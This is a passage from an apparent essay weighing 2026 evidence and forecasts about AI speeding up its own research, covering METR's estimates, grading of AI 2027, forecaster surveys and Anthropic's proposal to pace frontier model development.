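Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want methods that work, even if no one understands why. Trying one plausible idea after another would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

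The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years before they did, because other researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a good way to handle long sequences. An AI system that could draw on the whole literature and keep combining ideas without tiring might have found it sooner.

This reply answers Ord's objection well. Many successes in the history of AI needed little new theory, and djbinder's count of solved problems suggests that AI's mathematical results depend less on easy counterexamples than Patel concedes. But the transformer example benefits from hindsight, because a system working from the literature of 2015 would have had to choose among thousands of combinations of ideas that looked about as promising. Testing each one would have taken computing power, and small tests would have understated the transformer's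 value.

Patel's argument is therefore strongest for the parts of AI research where tests need few resources and give clear results. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that the methods behind the proofs should work on anything people can definitely test. For choices about the largest training runs, OpenAI's report that its agents helped with key insights about pretraining is more direct evidence than any theorem, because it bears on whether AI has begun to make those choices well.

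### How earlier forecasts have done

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that by early 2026 measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

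In November the same group concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier finding was about what the models can do, while this one is about how much they help their developers. Both can be true, because a recent speed-up in research takes time to appear in the models. Still, it is odd for research to be ahead of the scenario when the models were so recently behind it. If later models don't catch up, the most likely explanation is that METR's estimate was too high.

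The group's dates moved several times during the year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI able to replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements explained part of the change. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon such a system would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had changed their dates only slightly and felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

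Less than three months later, METR's findings surprised them. Even under their most aggressive assumptions, they had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November at less than 4%. They responded mainly by looking for errors in their model, but such a large surprise is also a reason to question the measurement, which METR calls highly uncertain.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.25, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and that METR's implied figure of 1.7 has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of 1.5. Treating each as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and combining them gives a best estimate of about 1.4. Someone who moves all the way to 1.7 gives the earlier forecast no weight. That needs an argument, though it may be justified, since METR saw evidence that nobody had at the time of the forecast.

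Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026 was also too low if METR's main estimate is right. The miss is smaller than METR's factor of 2 suggests, because that factor includes causes other than AI and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3. Greenblatt has done better in judging Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI", roughly meaning systems as able as top experts in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and AI agents still struggle to run a research project alone.

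The sceptics underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, while Anthropic seems to have overestimated how soon AI would become an all-round expert. Tadepalli suspects that people react much more strongly to underestimates of AI than to overestimates.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is a pilot study of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions. The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown ninefold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 729-fold a year over the two. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

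METR also asked both groups what would change their forecasts. If AI outdid people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that to happen by 2027. Both groups had thus identified long, open-ended projects as the informative test a year before the famous proofs, and agents had not passed it in the experiments of 2026.

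Nobody can score this forecast until the end of 2028, but recent trends allow a rough comparison. Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's estimate using models from all developers is a further speed-up of 1.4 times. Multiplied together, these put the current pace at about 2.7 times that of 2022 to 2024. If that pace lasts, progress could come close to the threshold that the superforecasters gave an 8% chance. The comparison uses a shorter baseline than the question did. Much of the speed-up also came from reasoning models, so the faster pace would not vindicate those who expected automated research to cause it.

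The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. The experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The medians could easily have been different with so few participants, but they suggest that much of the public argument over self-improvement is about what faster AI progress would do to the world.

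### What expert opinion adds

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts. Cotra, Todd, Mowshowitz, Patel and the AI Futures group all relied on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so the shift to earlier dates in November was largely a response to the same news.

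Cotra's and Tadepalli's reasoning is still useful because anyone can check it without trusting either of them. Cotra worked out how large an uplift the acceleration would require, and Tadepalli worked out what such an uplift would mean for a company's choices. They reached different conclusions from the same data, so comparing their reasoning shows which assumptions matter.

People with confidential evidence can tell readers things they couldn't work out by reasoning. What METR's staff saw at Anthropic, for example, changed their minds. Amodei had described faster progress two months earlier, and METR's findings broadly support what he wrote. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have believed the companies sooner. But the companies have a poor record of predicting dates, which is a good reason to trust insiders' reports about the present more than their predictions.

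Commercial interests make executives' statements harder to interpret. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, backed a joint statement, reprinted by Clark, which says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It adds that how much this would accelerate progress is hard to predict. Like METR's findings, the claim about automation may please investors but also invites regulation.

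In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but that he now favours it, because the models have become capable enough to be both dangerous and worth studying. This change of position is more informative than another warning would have been. He has warned about AI's risks for years, so another warning would have been unsurprising whether or not recursive self-improvement was near.

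A company's sacrifices also help to show how seriously it takes its own forecast. In November, Amodei followed his warning with proposals for legislation and voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One proposal, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), is that Anthropic wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström finds this hopelessly short. Over six generations of models, it would add up to 12 weeks. We might expect more from a company certain that a runaway loop was months away, though Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else.
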